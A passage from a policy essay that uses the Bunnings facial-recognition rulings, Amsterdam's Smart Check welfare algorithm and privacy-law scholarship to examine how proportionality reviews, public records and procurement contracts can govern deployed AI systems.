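The strongest objection to applying the shop reasoning to other AI systems is that Kind and the tribunal applied the same three factors to Bunnings and reached opposite results. If the factors can support either result, a company that reviews its own system can reach whatever conclusion it wants. An applicant or claimant would then learn very little from hearing that the employer's software passed a proportionality test.

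Readers can trace the difference between the two decisions mainly to the tribunal's choice of a narrower aim and a looser standard of belief. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, attributes more of it to the facts. That is partly right, since the two decision-makers weighed some of the evidence differently, but much of that weighing depended on what they thought the evidence had to show. Critics can dispute both of the tribunal's choices, and parliament could change them.

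This makes the disagreement useful to lawyers and legislators. A company planning a launch still can't predict the verdict, but it can run the test under both definitions of the aim and both standards of belief. Before its pilot, Smart Check would have passed a test of reasonable belief, because the internal results were good, but failed a test that required proof in real use. That was a good reason to run a pilot rather than go straight to a full launch. After the pilot, it failed under both standards, whether the aim was to catch more errors or to bother fewer people.

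The Bunnings objection has little force if the verdict doesn't change. If the verdict does change, the reviewer knows which choice it depends on and can leave that choice to someone outside the team that wants the system. This won't settle disagreements about how much a stranger's privacy is worth.

A numerical limit would not remove the disagreement either. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* observes that capability thresholds can include an unstated tolerance for risk. Two companies with different limits may disagree as deeply as Kind and the tribunal, but neither has to explain why it chose its limit.

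The reply depends on the reasoning being published. Anyone can compare the Bunnings decisions because their reasoning is public, but most of the ICO's reasoning on Facewatch is not. A company's private review would be no easier to check than the ICO's Facewatch decision.

### What carries over and what doesn't

The practice of stating an aim carries over to almost any AI system deployed for a purpose. An employer that writes down "reduce the time recruiters spend reading applications" can't later take credit for finding more diligent staff. Comparing a system with its alternatives also carries over, and it doesn't require a perfect experiment. Amsterdam, for example, learned a lot by measuring its own caseworkers.

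The reasoning about records also carries over to other AI systems, and records are more useful when outsiders can test them. Data protection law stopped the city from giving journalists the real applicants' data. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists instead sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the data and returned only overall results. The investigation found that Smart Check also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for. Employers and other public bodies could use the same arrangement.

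Records also need updating. The Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the city's claim that the program judges applications better than staff do. Another city relying on the entry would learn what was hoped for before the pilot but not the pilot's results.

Reviewers of other AI systems have to do the weighing again, because the people affected, the harm and the available safeguards are all different. In Bunnings, the tribunal weighed a brief scan of shoppers' faces against violence in large hardware stores. The result is the least reusable part of the decision. It doesn't help a reviewer weigh a faster hiring process against an applicant's chance of a job, or decide whether a city may delay a hundred honest people's benefits to stop one fraud.

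Privacy regulators' powers have limits as well. Data protection law generally applies when someone processes personal data, and the right to private life covers a somewhat different area. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that a phone book contains personal data but doesn't necessarily intrude on anyone's private life, while a stalker may violate someone's private life without processing any data about them.

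Some harms from AI fall outside privacy law. A chatbot that helps someone design a poison may process no personal data about the victim, and a privacy commissioner has no obvious power to stop its release. The Hague court extended privacy law by treating protection against discrimination as part of private life, a step that van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius call innovative. But SyRI linked people's records, so privacy was already at issue, and the same step would not bring every unsafe AI system under privacy law.

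Mukundan and colleagues therefore propose using whichever legal route fits the institution, including public-law review, sector regulators and conditions in public contracts. Contracts may be the quickest. A hospital could refuse to buy a diagnostic program until the supplier shows how it compares with the hospital's current practice, and could reserve the right to stop using it if the results in its own wards are worse.
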